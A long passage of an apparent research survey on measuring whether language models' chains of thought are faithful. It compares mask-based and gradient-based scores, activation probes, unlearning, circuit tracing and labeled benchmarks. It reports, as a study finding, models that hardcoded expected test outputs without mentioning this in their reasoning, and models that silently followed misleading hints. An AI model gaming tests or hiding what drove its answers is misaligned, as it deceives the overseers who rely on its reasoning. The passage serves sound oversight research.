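KL-DE also has a problem with models that are very sure of their answers, as models often are after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues found that, in a model they had trained to repair faulty code, KL-DE scores depended strongly on the entropy of the model's answers, sometimes rising as entropy increased and sometimes falling. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly over the same range of entropy.

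When a model gives its answer a probability near 1 without the mask, KL-DE is roughly −ln r, where r is the probability of the same answer with the mask. If a model is 99.9% sure of A and the mask reduces that to 0.1%, the score is 6.9 nats. If the mask reduces it to 0.001%, the score is 11.5. In both cases the masked model is nearly certain of B instead, so it is hard to see why the second should count as so much less faithful. A few traces with scores this high can dominate an average. If the model is almost certain of A with and without the mask, the score is close to 0.

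The two-option case shows why gradient shares are steadier. Let *z* be the model's log-odds for its answer and *p* the resulting probability. The gradient of −ln *p* with respect to a token's embedding is then −(1 − *p*) times the gradient of *z*. As the model becomes more certain, the factor 1 − *p* shrinks every token's gradient equally, so it cancels when one sum is divided by another. With more options or longer answers, the cancellation is only approximate.

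Uncertainty also affects a newer measure of this kind. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, have a capable language model map which steps of a trace logically support which later ones. They then use KL divergence to measure how much of the tested model's reliance on earlier steps goes beyond that map. In one check, they told Qwen3-30B that an expert agreed with its earlier answer and instructed it not to mention this. The tip concerned only the answer, so only the answer's unfaithfulness score should have risen. That score rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of math problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on another, while the score for the whole trace did not rise.

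But the answer score also rose with the entropy of the answer in every model and dataset Liu and colleagues tested, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. They interpret this as evidence that models tend to be less certain of less faithful answers. The correlation could equally result from how the score works, because when the supporting steps already make an answer certain, the other steps have no uncertainty left to remove and the score will be low. Anyone comparing an easy task with a hard one would need to rule out this explanation first.

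### What a mask hides and what it lets through

Averaged over many traces, KL-DE would equal I(P; A | C) if p(A | C) were the true distribution of answers given the reasoning. In practice, p(A | C) is the model's output distribution when part of its input is suddenly unavailable. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same mask, but to make models rely more on their reasoning, and its experiments show several ways this output distribution can differ from the true one.

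The prompt usually contains the question, and the model may need it to express its answer. Reasoning that ends "so the claim is wrong" doesn't determine whether to answer true or false without the claim itself. Wang and colleagues therefore left the options visible on multiple-choice tasks and masked only 80% of the question's tokens on true-or-false tasks. When they hid the whole question from Llama-3.1-8B, which they had trained to work under the mask, its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 76.6% to 71.4%. KL-DE would treat this kind of dependence as a shortcut. An experimenter could leave part of the prompt visible, but would then have to decide which part for each type of task, which brings back some of the task-specific design that the method was meant to remove.

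The mask also lets information through, because the model computed its internal states for the reasoning tokens while it could still read the prompt, and those states can carry information that the words do not. Wang and colleagues prove that the mask removes the direct connection from prompt to answer, but note that it leaves this indirect one in place. A hint could therefore influence the answer through those states without appearing in the text, and KL-DE could still be low.

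Deleting the prompt and having the model read the reasoning from scratch would close that route, but masking and deletion give different results. When Wang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots on a set of school science questions, their trained Llama model changed its answer 64% of the time under the mask and 37% of the time with the question deleted.

Finally, the mask can disrupt the model by creating a condition it never encountered in training. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so blocking some tokens gives more weight to the rest. If an answer token gives 40% of its attention to the prompt and 60% to the reasoning, masking the prompt multiplies the weight on every reasoning token by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of irrelevant context, separates the effect of blocking tokens from the effect of this reweighting.

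The mask lowers some models' accuracy more than others'. When Wang and colleagues applied it to models they had not retrained, Qwen3-8B lost 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of science questions, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 4.8 and 6.2. The DeepSeek model may have relied more on the prompt, or the mask may just have disrupted its processing more. KL-DE can't distinguish these explanations, which is a particular concern because Jia and colleagues' validation compared Qwen3-8B with a larger model from the same DeepSeek series.

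One way to check for disruption is to compare a model's activations after an intervention with their normal variation across inputs. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does this and finds that its interventions kept activations within the normal range. Researchers could run the same check on masked models before relying on their KL scores.

### What a gradient share leaves out

Grad-DE uses gradients instead of a mask, so the model processes the whole trace normally. It also includes an indirect effect that the mask does not block, because a small change to a prompt token alters the internal states at the reasoning tokens that follow it. Grad-DE is therefore a broader measure than KL-DE, but it will rarely be near 0, even for a model that follows its reasoning closely, because the question affects how the model processes that reasoning.

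A bigger difficulty is that the formulas add up gradients over tokens without adjusting for the number of tokens. If every token had the same gradient, a 200-token prompt followed by 400 tokens of reasoning would give a Grad-Nec of about 0.67, ignoring the answer tokens. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it would be about 0.91, so a model would look more faithful just for writing more. Real gradients are not equal, but a comparison of two models that write at different lengths still needs some control for length.

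Pala and colleagues report that a small subset of tokens had gradient-based scores several orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so they took logarithms before using the scores. Formatting just before the answer, such as the marker that opens an answer box, could also score highly because of its position. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec use raw sums, so a handful of tokens could determine the result for a trace. Jia and colleagues' scores may be distributed somewhat differently, because they don't multiply each gradient by the embedding as Pala and colleagues do.

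A gradient also describes only the effect of a tiny change. The answer might not change at all after a slight shift in the number 13, yet change completely if the reasoning said 16 instead. Jia and colleagues use gradients as an approximation because testing real changes to every token would take too much compute during training.

The most obvious limit is access, since computing gradients requires the model's weights. Jia and colleagues say the KL scores can be used without weights, but the user still has to control the model's attention mask, which ordinary access to a proprietary model doesn't allow. Their fallback is to run an open reference model on the other model's prompt, reasoning and answer. This reasonably tests whether the reasoning contains what a reader needs. As they acknowledge, it can't show whether the original model used its reasoning, because a reference model that can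 solve the question from the prompt will get a low KL-Nec whatever the original model did.

### Training runs as a further test

Jia and colleagues also used the metrics to track models during reinforcement learning, with and without changes designed to route more information through the reasoning. Because they compared versions of the same model, developer and size can't explain the differences in scores.

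In the code-repair runs, models learned to pass the visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs in a lookup table. After ordinary training, this hardcoding almost never appeared in the reasoning. Three of the four modified training methods made it much more visible there and also lowered Grad-DE. The fourth, which blocks only the learning signal along the direct route from prompt to answer, had neither effect.

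That agreement is encouraging, but it partly follows from how disclosure was tested. The main test was whether the reasoning contained the lookup-table code. If it did, the model could copy the code into its answer, which would automatically lower the entropy and shift the gradient toward the reasoning. It is unclear whether the metrics would detect disclosure when a model wrote "I'll just hardcode the test cases" in its reasoning and left the code for the answer.

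In the most informative run, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems without hints, then tested it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. They trained one version normally and another in which only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the weight updates. Both versions followed the wrong hints at similar rates, but the ordinary version acknowledged them less and less as training went on, while the modified version kept acknowledging them. The modified version scored better on Entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec, including when the comparison was limited to cases where the model had followed the hint. Here the metrics tracked how openly the two models acknowledged hints that they followed about equally often. However, the modified training acts on gradients at the reasoning tokens, so it could have raised Grad-Nec for reasons that have little to do with openness.

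## Detectors that use activations, circuits and weights

Anyone who can compute a model's gradients can also read its activations and change its weights. Several groups have used this white-box access to score individual traces or explanations. They read activations, copy them from one run to another, remove knowledge from the weights, or draw a graph of the computation.

### Reading activations with a linear probe

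A linear probe takes the activations at one layer and token, a list of numbers **h**, and turns them into a probability:

P(faithful) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and *b* = −0.6, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5, and the probability would be 0.62. A real probe has thousands of weights, and training sets them to the values that best separate traces already labeled faithful or unfaithful.

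Running a probe takes one pass of the model over the trace and a single weighted sum, but producing the labels to train it takes much more work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) trained probes to predict how one model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, would react to a disturbance in its reasoning, for example by bypassing an error or carrying it forward. Claude Haiku sorted 21,238 continuations into classes to provide the labels. On balanced samples, the probes were 13 to 29 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class.

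### Patching activations between runs

A probe shows only that activations correlate with a label, while activation patching changes the activations and measures the effect. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) uses patching to compare what drives a model's answer with what drives its explanation.

In one of their examples, a sentence describes two girls in a room with blue curtains, and the model must say whether the room could have red curtains. The method runs the model in three ways:

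- The clean run uses the original sentence, and the model answers "no".
- The corrupted run replaces "blue" with "red", which should change the answer to "yes".
- The patched run uses the corrupted sentence but overwrites the activations at one token and layer with those from the clean run.

Suppose the probability of "no" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run. The effect of that token and layer is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Repeating this for all *T* tokens and *L* layers gives a grid of effects on the answer, and the same procedure gives a grid for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two grids, which ranges from −1 to 1.

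This takes *T* × *L* passes for a *T*-token question and an *L*-layer model. With 60 tokens and 42 layers, that is 2,520 passes per question, or about 2.5 million for 1,000 questions. The replacement words must also have the same number of tokens as the originals, which makes the method hard to automate for new tasks.

A bigger problem is that two grids can match when the explanation is false. For the curtain question, one Gemma model wrongly explained that the sentence gave no information about the curtains' color, but its explanation scored 0.74. Another Gemma model's explanation was confused but did mention the blue curtains, and it scored 0.14. The score measures whether the same parts of the input influenced the answer and the explanation, but not whether the explanation describes that influence correctly. Yeo and colleagues also tested only explanations written after the answer, so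 their results don't directly concern chains of thought.

### Unlearning one step at a time

A model can often work out a deleted step again. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the knowledge behind each step from the model itself. Their method has four stages:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a chain of thought. The method keeps only questions on which the two answers agree.
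2. A program splits the chain of thought into sentences.
3. For each sentence, the researchers train a fresh copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. They update only part of each layer, where earlier work suggests models store facts, and add a penalty for changing the model's predictions on unrelated text.
4. Each altered copy answers the question without writing any reasoning.

If any copy of the model gives a new answer after unlearning a sentence, the whole chain counts as faithful. A softer score measures how much probability the original answer loses after each sentence is unlearned.

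The method changed the answer for 22% to 71% of traces, depending on the model and dataset. It outperformed Lanham and colleagues' test of adding mistakes in 12 of 16 comparisons. The method is useful because it works on questions that a model can answer without writing anything, where perturbation tests are least effective. But it excludes every question on which reasoning changed the answer. For the same reason, Zaman and Srivastava could apply it to hinted questions only if the model also chose the hinted option without reasoning.

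The percentages depend heavily on how strongly the researchers train the model to forget. In trial runs with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school science questions, raising the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0001 raised the share of "faithful" traces from 10% to 97%. At the highest rate, the model also changed about 19% of its answers to other questions. Tutek and colleagues therefore chose the highest rate that left about 95% of those answers unchanged. On the science questions, that rate was 0.0001 for Phi-3 and 0.000005 for Mistral.

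Even with the chosen settings, the amount of unlearning varies by model and dataset. The probability of the target sentence fell by 72% for Mistral on one dataset but by only 19% for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Phi-3 on StrategyQA also had the lowest faithfulness score, at 22%. Its reasoning may be less faithful there, or the unlearning may just have removed less of it.

Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound, because a model may have another way to reach the answer. That holds only if accidental changes are rare. A trace passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so it has several chances to pass by accident. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the science questions, unlearning a sentence changed 1.7% of answers to other questions. With about eight sentences per trace, roughly 13% of traces would pass by accident if the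 accidents were independent. The reported score was 40%, so accidents can't explain most of it. However, forgetting any true sentence about the topic might also change the answer, whether or not the model had used that sentence. A good control would be to unlearn relevant sentences that the model never wrote.

Each dataset of about 230 questions took 16 to 20 hours on one or two GPUs, or roughly 36 seconds per sentence. At that rate, 1,000 traces of 200 steps would take about 12 weeks. None of the models tested had more than 8 billion parameters.

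### Comparing a circuit with the written steps

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's written reasoning with a map of its computation. The method starts with circuit tracing, which replaces part of each layer with a separately trained component called a transcoder. The transcoder breaks dense activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Circuit tracing then produces a graph in which each link shows how much one feature contributes to another or to the next token.

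Tracing every token takes too much memory, so the CIE-Scorer method first picks a few tokens from each sentence. To choose them, it discards tokens the model was very sure of, then replaces each remaining token and has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. It keeps the tokens whose replacement changes the rest of the sentence the most.

A small neural network compresses each sentence's circuit into a list of numbers. To represent the written text, the method averages the model's activations at layer 15 over the words of each sentence. It then builds two graphs with one node per sentence, linking each sentence to the next and to later ones with similar content. Finally, it measures the distance between the two graphs, and a large distance is supposed to mean that the trace is unfaithful.

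Shen and colleagues tested CIE-Scorer on Llama-3.1-8B traces from FaithCoT-Bench, which human annotators had labeled faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark's four subsets come from AQuA, LogiQA, TruthfulQA and HLE-Bio, a set of advanced biomedical questions. CIE-Scorer's accuracy was between 69% and 78%. An earlier method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of the subsets, even on an 80-gigabyte GPU. CIE-Scorer needed about half as much peak memory and finished all four.

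Both graphs come from the model's activations, so neither is an independent reading of what the text means. The distance between them also doesn't indicate unfaithfulness by itself. Shen and colleagues use the labels to train the networks so that faithful traces get small distances and unfaithful traces get large ones, and the detector may therefore be learning any difference between the two groups.

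The transfer results give some reason to suspect this. A detector trained on HLE-Bio did slightly better on LogiQA than one trained on LogiQA itself, as measured by F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. But most transfers to or from AQuA kept less than half of the F1 score.

### VERITAS and its lens

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026; a different team from CASE's) uses a simpler classifier but gives it more structured input. Its detector, VERITAS, translates activations into words and tracks how those words change across layers and as the reasoning proceeds.

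The translation uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. Let **h**_ℓ,*t* be the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, and let *L* be the last layer. For each layer, the lens estimates a matrix

**J**_ℓ = average over *t* of Σ_*t′*≥*t* ∂**h**_*L*,*t′* / ∂**h**_ℓ,*t*.

Wang and colleagues compute a matrix, **J**_ℓ, that describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer at that token and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 short passages of ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by **J**_ℓ converts it into the format of the last layer, which the model's usual output step turns into scores for words. Each word therefore has a direction at every layer, and the cosine similarity between an activation and that direction measures how strongly the activation pushes the model toward producing the word.

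VERITAS divides each trace into five equal phases and, for each layer and phase, averages the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses. It then averages the difference between faithful and unfaithful traces across questions that have both. The words that best match this difference become "anchors". With the model Qwen3, the anchors for faithful traces related more to the task ("question", "prompt") and, later on, to checking ("verify", "correct"), while those for unfaithful traces related more to explaining and reporting ("explain", "answer").

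A new trace gets three sets of features:

- *Map* records how well the activations match the anchors overall at each layer and phase.
- *Profile* records how well they match each anchor, averaged over the places where that anchor was selected.
- *Dynamics* records whether the matches keep changing in the same direction from one phase or layer to the next.

For *Dynamics*, suppose a trace's similarities to "question" and "explain" are 0.30 and 0.10 in one phase, 0.25 and 0.15 in the next, and 0.20 and 0.20 in the third. Both changes are (−0.05, +0.05), so the cosine between them is 1. If the third phase returned to 0.30 and 0.10, the second change would be (+0.05, −0.05) and the cosine would be −1.

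The features go into a logistic regression, the same type of formula as the linear probe above. The table shows results for the full version of VERITAS on the two models tested, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of faithful traces that a detector labels correctly and the share of unfaithful traces that it labels correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns give AUROC for a plain probe on the final token of the reasoning and for answer tracing, which tracks the answer's probability as the reasoning proceeds.

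| Subset | Model | VERITAS, balanced accuracy | VERITAS, AUROC | Plain probe, AUROC | Answer tracing, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Qwen3 | 0.765 | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.736 |
| AQuA | Llama 3.1 | 0.720 | 0.758 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| LogiQA | Qwen3 | 0.719 | 0.744 | 0.594 | 0.735 |
| LogiQA | Llama 3.1 | 0.688 | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 | 0.768 | 0.804 | 0.605 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 | 0.773 | 0.795 | 0.625 | 0.793 |
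| HLE-Bio | Qwen3 | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.549 | 0.577 |
| HLE-Bio | Llama 3.1 | 0.621 | 0.627 | 0.622 | 0.482 |

VERITAS has the highest AUROC of the three methods in every row, but in five of the eight rows it beats the better alternative by about 0.01 or less. The table may also overstate its performance, because Wang and colleagues report the configuration with the best balanced accuracy. For Qwen3, the full version averages 0.72 over the four subsets in the table, but between 0.67 and 0.70 in their tests with fixed settings. VERITAS also beat language-model judges by a wide margin, but those judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

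### What "88 to 90%" retained means

Wang and colleagues trained VERITAS on one subset and tested it unchanged on the others. It kept 88% to 90% of the balanced accuracy it had when trained on the target subset. These percentages overstate how well it transfers, because guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores 0.72 on familiar data would keep 69% even if it fell to guessing on new data. If it kept 88%, it would score about 0.63 and lose around two-fifths of its advantage over guessing. In AUROC, VERITAS kept 86% to 87% and the plain probe kept 85%, so the anchors did little to improve transfer by that measure.

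Wang and colleagues also trained the classifier on Llama 3.1 and applied it to Qwen3. Because the models have different numbers of layers (32 and 36), they merged the layers into groups by relative depth. The classifier kept 81% of its balanced accuracy with seven groups and 89% with three. Given Qwen3's own scores with those groupings, these percentages correspond to balanced accuracies of about 0.56 and 0.60. Some signal carries over between the models, but it is too weak to rely on for a single trace.

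### Whose activations are these?

A more basic limit of VERITAS as a measure of faithfulness is that it mostly reads activations from models that did not produce the answers. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the traces in FaithCoT-Bench. Wang and colleagues fed the finished traces to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and read their activations. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the traces, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote only some of them.

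Suppose GPT-4o-mini remembered an answer and then invented a derivation. The memory was in GPT-4o-mini's activations, but when Qwen3 reads the derivation, its activations show how Qwen3 responds to the text, and Qwen3 may never have seen the question. VERITAS is then more like an LLM judge whose assessment we read from its activations instead of its written verdict. This could still be useful, especially for closed models, but it can only detect unfaithfulness that shows in the text.

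The results fit this interpretation. VERITAS did slightly better on average with Qwen3 than with Llama 3.1, although Llama 3.1 wrote some of the traces. If access to the original computation were important, we would expect that to give Llama 3.1 some advantage. This is weak evidence, since the two models differ in other ways. Testing each model only on its own traces, as Shen and colleagues did with Llama, would settle the question.

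### Nine tasks and their shortcuts

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a testbed of nine tasks to compare probes with methods that only read the text (*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, 2026). Most tasks use reasoning by Qwen3-32B. In three, a detector must predict what a model will do next, such as whether it will soon stop reasoning. In two, it must determine whether a user's opinion or a professor's hint influenced the answer, and in another two, whether an answer or the length of a trace is unusual for that model. The last two tasks are estimating how undecided the model is partway through its reasoning and choosing which sentences to keep in a shortened trace.

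The labels come mostly from running the model many times. For example, a partial trace counts as about to end only if at least 45 of 50 continuations end soon. Each task also tests the detector on data unlike its training data, such as everyday physical problems for a detector trained on moral dilemmas.

No method was best on every task. Every probe predicted when reasoning would stop with an AUROC above 0.90 on unfamiliar data, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance because it nearly always predicted that the model was about to stop. GPT-5.2 was generally better than the probes at judging whether a trace was unusually long.

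The professor task is closest to the hint test. Ivanova and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the share of influenced traces it caught by the share of uninfluenced traces it cleared, so guessing gives 0.25. GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 on familiar data and 0.46 on unfamiliar data. A classifier that only counted words fell from 0.65 to 0.40. A probe that read activations across the whole trace rose from 0.60 to 0.67, the best result on the unfamiliar data. But on the similar task about users' opinions, the probes fell to chance.

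High scores on familiar data often came from shortcuts. When Ivanova and colleagues first tried hints that could point to wrong answers, GPT-5.2 had an AUROC above 0.96 because it could often check whether the answer was right, so they switched to using only correct hints. On the opinion task, a model is easier to sway when it is already unsure. A baseline that measured only this uncertainty, and nothing about the user, had an AUROC of 0.83 on unfamiliar data. A detector can therefore score well even on unfamiliar data without detecting the influence it is supposed to find.

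### Labels, weights and signals the model may not use

VERITAS, CIE-Scorer and ordinary probes all need labeled traces, and they learn whatever the labels measure. If a judge supplied the labels, the probe will reproduce the judge's standard and mistakes. Collecting labels for each new task also removes much of the benefit of a detector. Some probes even fail to transfer between correct and incorrect answers on the same task.

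All these methods need open weights too, unless the user settles for replaying traces through another model. Most must also be refitted for each new model. A probe's weights can't be reused on a model whose activations have a different size or arrangement. Circuit tracing needs new transcoders, VERITAS needs a new lens, and unlearning needs a new search for the right strength. Developers could refit the methods for their own models, but the scores would not automatically be comparable with another developer's.

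Even with better data, a probe can find information in activations that the model never uses for its answer. If a prompt mentions a professor's opinion, the model has to process those words, so a probe could probably detect the opinion even if it had no effect on the answer. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations along the direction that the probe found, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did for decisions to call a tool. But a successful test shows only that the signal can affect the answer. Researchers still have to establish whether it did so in a particular trace, and whether the written reasoning describes its role correctly.

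## Checking the measures against labeled examples

To test a faithfulness measure, researchers need traces they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. They can construct these by controlling why a model gives an answer, or ask people to label ordinary traces. VERITAS, for example, was trained on human labels.

### Ranking pairs of explanations

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a grade for measures called diagnosticity. Take two explanations of the same answer, *u* and *v*, where *u* is the more faithful. The diagnosticity of a measure F is the probability that F also ranks *u* higher:

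D(F) = P(F ranks *u* above *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v*).

If F puts 70 out of 100 such pairs in the right order, its estimated diagnosticity is 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5.

Chan and colleagues studied explanations that score how much each word mattered to a text classifier. They had noticed that existing measures contradicted each other. For example, when they compared four explanations of how one film review was classified, the explanation ranked first by one measure was ranked last by another.

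The definition requires pairs known to differ in faithfulness, but nobody can collect them while people still disagree about how to measure it. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox. They instead gave *v* random word scores, which makes *u* very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if *u* is more faithful in each pair with a probability above 1 − ε, the resulting diagnosticity is off by less than ε, apart from sampling error.

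However, a measure could reject random scores every time and still fail to tell a true explanation from a plausible false one. The approach also doesn't carry over to chains of thought, because a string of random words isn't an explanation.

### Changing what a model knows

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses plausible false explanations instead of noise. Its framework, Causal Diagnosticity, edits a model's knowledge so that the experimenter knows why the model gives an answer.

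One of their questions is whether Rihanna is a singer. They edit one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful for the researcher copy and unfaithful for the lawyer copy. A measure passes if, on the researcher copy, it gives that explanation a strictly higher score than the explanation that calls her a lawyer.

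In the main experiments, they made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and they supplied explanations that fit the edits instead of having the models write their own. There were four tasks:

- Fact checking uses questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". Paris fits France both as its capital and as a city in it. The edit changes the capitals, so only the explanation about cities still holds.
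- Object counting might ask how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, and the answer stays at two.
- Multi-hop reasoning uses 200 questions that need several facts, at least one of which the edit changes.

Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the diagnosticity of the five that apply to chains of thought, with Qwen's score first.

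| Measure | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler text | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

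No measure was reliably better than guessing across all tasks and models. Filler text did well on fact checking with Qwen but much worse than chance on the same task with Gemma. Paraphrasing was the most consistent, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases and significantly so in five, but never above 0.61. No measure beat chance significantly on multi-hop questions, although with only 200 pairs, a measure that was right 55% of the time would usually not reach significance either.

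The two remaining measures, which apply to explanations written after the answer, score far lower, between 0 and 0.08. These low scores are mostly an artifact of the scoring rule, which counts ties as failures. The measures produce coarse results, such as faithful or unfaithful, so the two explanations in a pair often tie. Labeling each explanation by coin flip would produce ties on half the pairs and score 0.25 rather than 0.5. Ties also lower the filler-text test's score. On fact checking with Qwen, the test scores 0.008 if it records only whether the answer changed and 0.824 if it records how much the answer's probability changed.

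The labels are also doubtful for the analogy task. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured which explanation in each pair the edited model assigned a higher probability. This should be the faithful one. It nearly always was for fact checking, but for analogies it was less than half the time, probably because the models had learned the real capitals too well. The highest score in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.94, comes from the analogy task. All the faithful explanations in that task follow one sentence pattern and all the unfaithful ones another, so a measure that responded to the wording could score close to 1 on one model and well below 0.5 on another.

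The results also depend on how the experimenter edits the model. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, scores on fact checking fell from 0.82 to 0.46 for filler text and from 0.75 to 0.48 for early answering. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of scores on this task and conclude that the editing method makes little difference. But that correlation comes almost entirely from the two coarse measures, which score near zero both times, and it drops to about −0.4 when they are excluded.

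The framework gives decent evidence that these measures are unreliable, but little about which is best. Testing Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters didn't show which was best either, because diagnosticity rose with size for some combinations of measure and task and fell for others.

### Two annotators and eight warning signs

*FaithCoT-Bench*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, uses human labels instead. It has 100 questions each on logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and algebra (AQuA), and 78 on biomedicine (HLE-Bio). Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the traces.

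Two experts in language-model reasoning read each question, chain of thought and final answer, and labeled the chain of thought faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. Under their instructions, reasoning with mistakes could still count as faithful. They worked separately at first, then discussed the cases where they disagreed or had low confidence. Finally, they cross-checked each other's labels and dropped any case they couldn't resolve.

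They looked for eight signs of unfaithfulness. Four suggest post-hoc reasoning:

- explaining the chosen option at length and neglecting the others
- giving no clear analysis of the rejected options
- revising earlier conclusions to fit the answer
- expressing confidence without support

The other four suggest a broken chain:

- skipping essential steps
- reversing a conclusion without explanation
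- offering weak or irrelevant justification
- writing mostly invalid steps

Skipped steps were the most common, at about a quarter of the unfaithful cases.

The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the domain. However, the benchmark describes this as the final agreement, after the discussions, so it is weak evidence of whether two people working alone would give the same labels.

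A more serious problem is that the signs may not indicate unfaithfulness. *FaithCoT-Bench* acknowledges that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning and treats the signs as practical substitutes, but some of them are weak. For example, a model may leave a step out of its written reasoning because it also skipped that step in its computation, in which case the written reasoning is accurate on that point.

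In one published example, a model answers a question about what the word "coma" originally stood for. It writes that the word comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concludes that it didn't stand for "cessation of motor activity" or any other phrase, and picks the correct option. The annotators marked this as unfaithful because, in their view, the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion appears consistent with that reasoning, since a word that comes from a Greek word for "deep sleep" is not an acronym.

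Two of the benchmark's eleven methods are baselines, one that assigns random labels and one that scores the text's fluency. Five methods edit the reasoning or shuffle the answer options, two use the model's answer probabilities, and two are language-model judges. One judge checks individual steps and the other rates the whole trace for faithfulness.

The judge that rated whole traces had the highest F1 in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and domain, with scores from 42 to 79 out of 100. Removing steps scored lower than random labels in 5 of the 16. F1 depends on how common unfaithful traces are, so these scores aren't comparable between domains. Random labels scored from 10 to 47.

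### What a wrong answer predicts

When Angdembay and colleagues reanalyzed the benchmark in 2026, they first had to establish what its labels meant. The benchmark sorts traces into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning is faithful. The documentation had swapped right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have reported results for right answers as results for wrong ones, and vice versa. The benchmark's maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

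The groups are far from even:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

About 45% of the traces with wrong answers are unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Someone could therefore predict the labels fairly well without reading any reasoning, by calling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful and every trace with a right answer faithful. This rule correctly labels 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) and 682 of the 963 faithful traces (71%). For a yes-or-no rule like this, AUROC is the average of those two shares, which is 0.70 here.

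Angdembay and colleagues compared this rule with purpose-built measures on the 633 traces that had scores for all of them. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate the unfaithfulness of all 1,303 traces from 0 to 100, without telling it the correct answers.

| Signal | All traces | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
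| Steps lacking support from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Prompted judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

None of the purpose-built measures scored higher than the wrong-answer rule, which isn't a usable detector because it needs the answer key. Counting unsupported steps worked no better than counting all steps. Only the judge scored higher than the rule, and it still did so on the smaller set of traces (0.771 against 0.697).

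Splitting the traces by correctness prevents a measure from scoring well just by predicting whether the answer is right. Among wrong answers, where a user most needs to know what went wrong, only the judge was detectably better than guessing. Its score of 0.679 is slightly inflated because it pools models and domains with different rates of unfaithfulness. Within single models, the judge scored between 0.60 and 0.66. It reached 0.88 on algebra questions with wrong answers but stayed below 0.64 in the other three domains.

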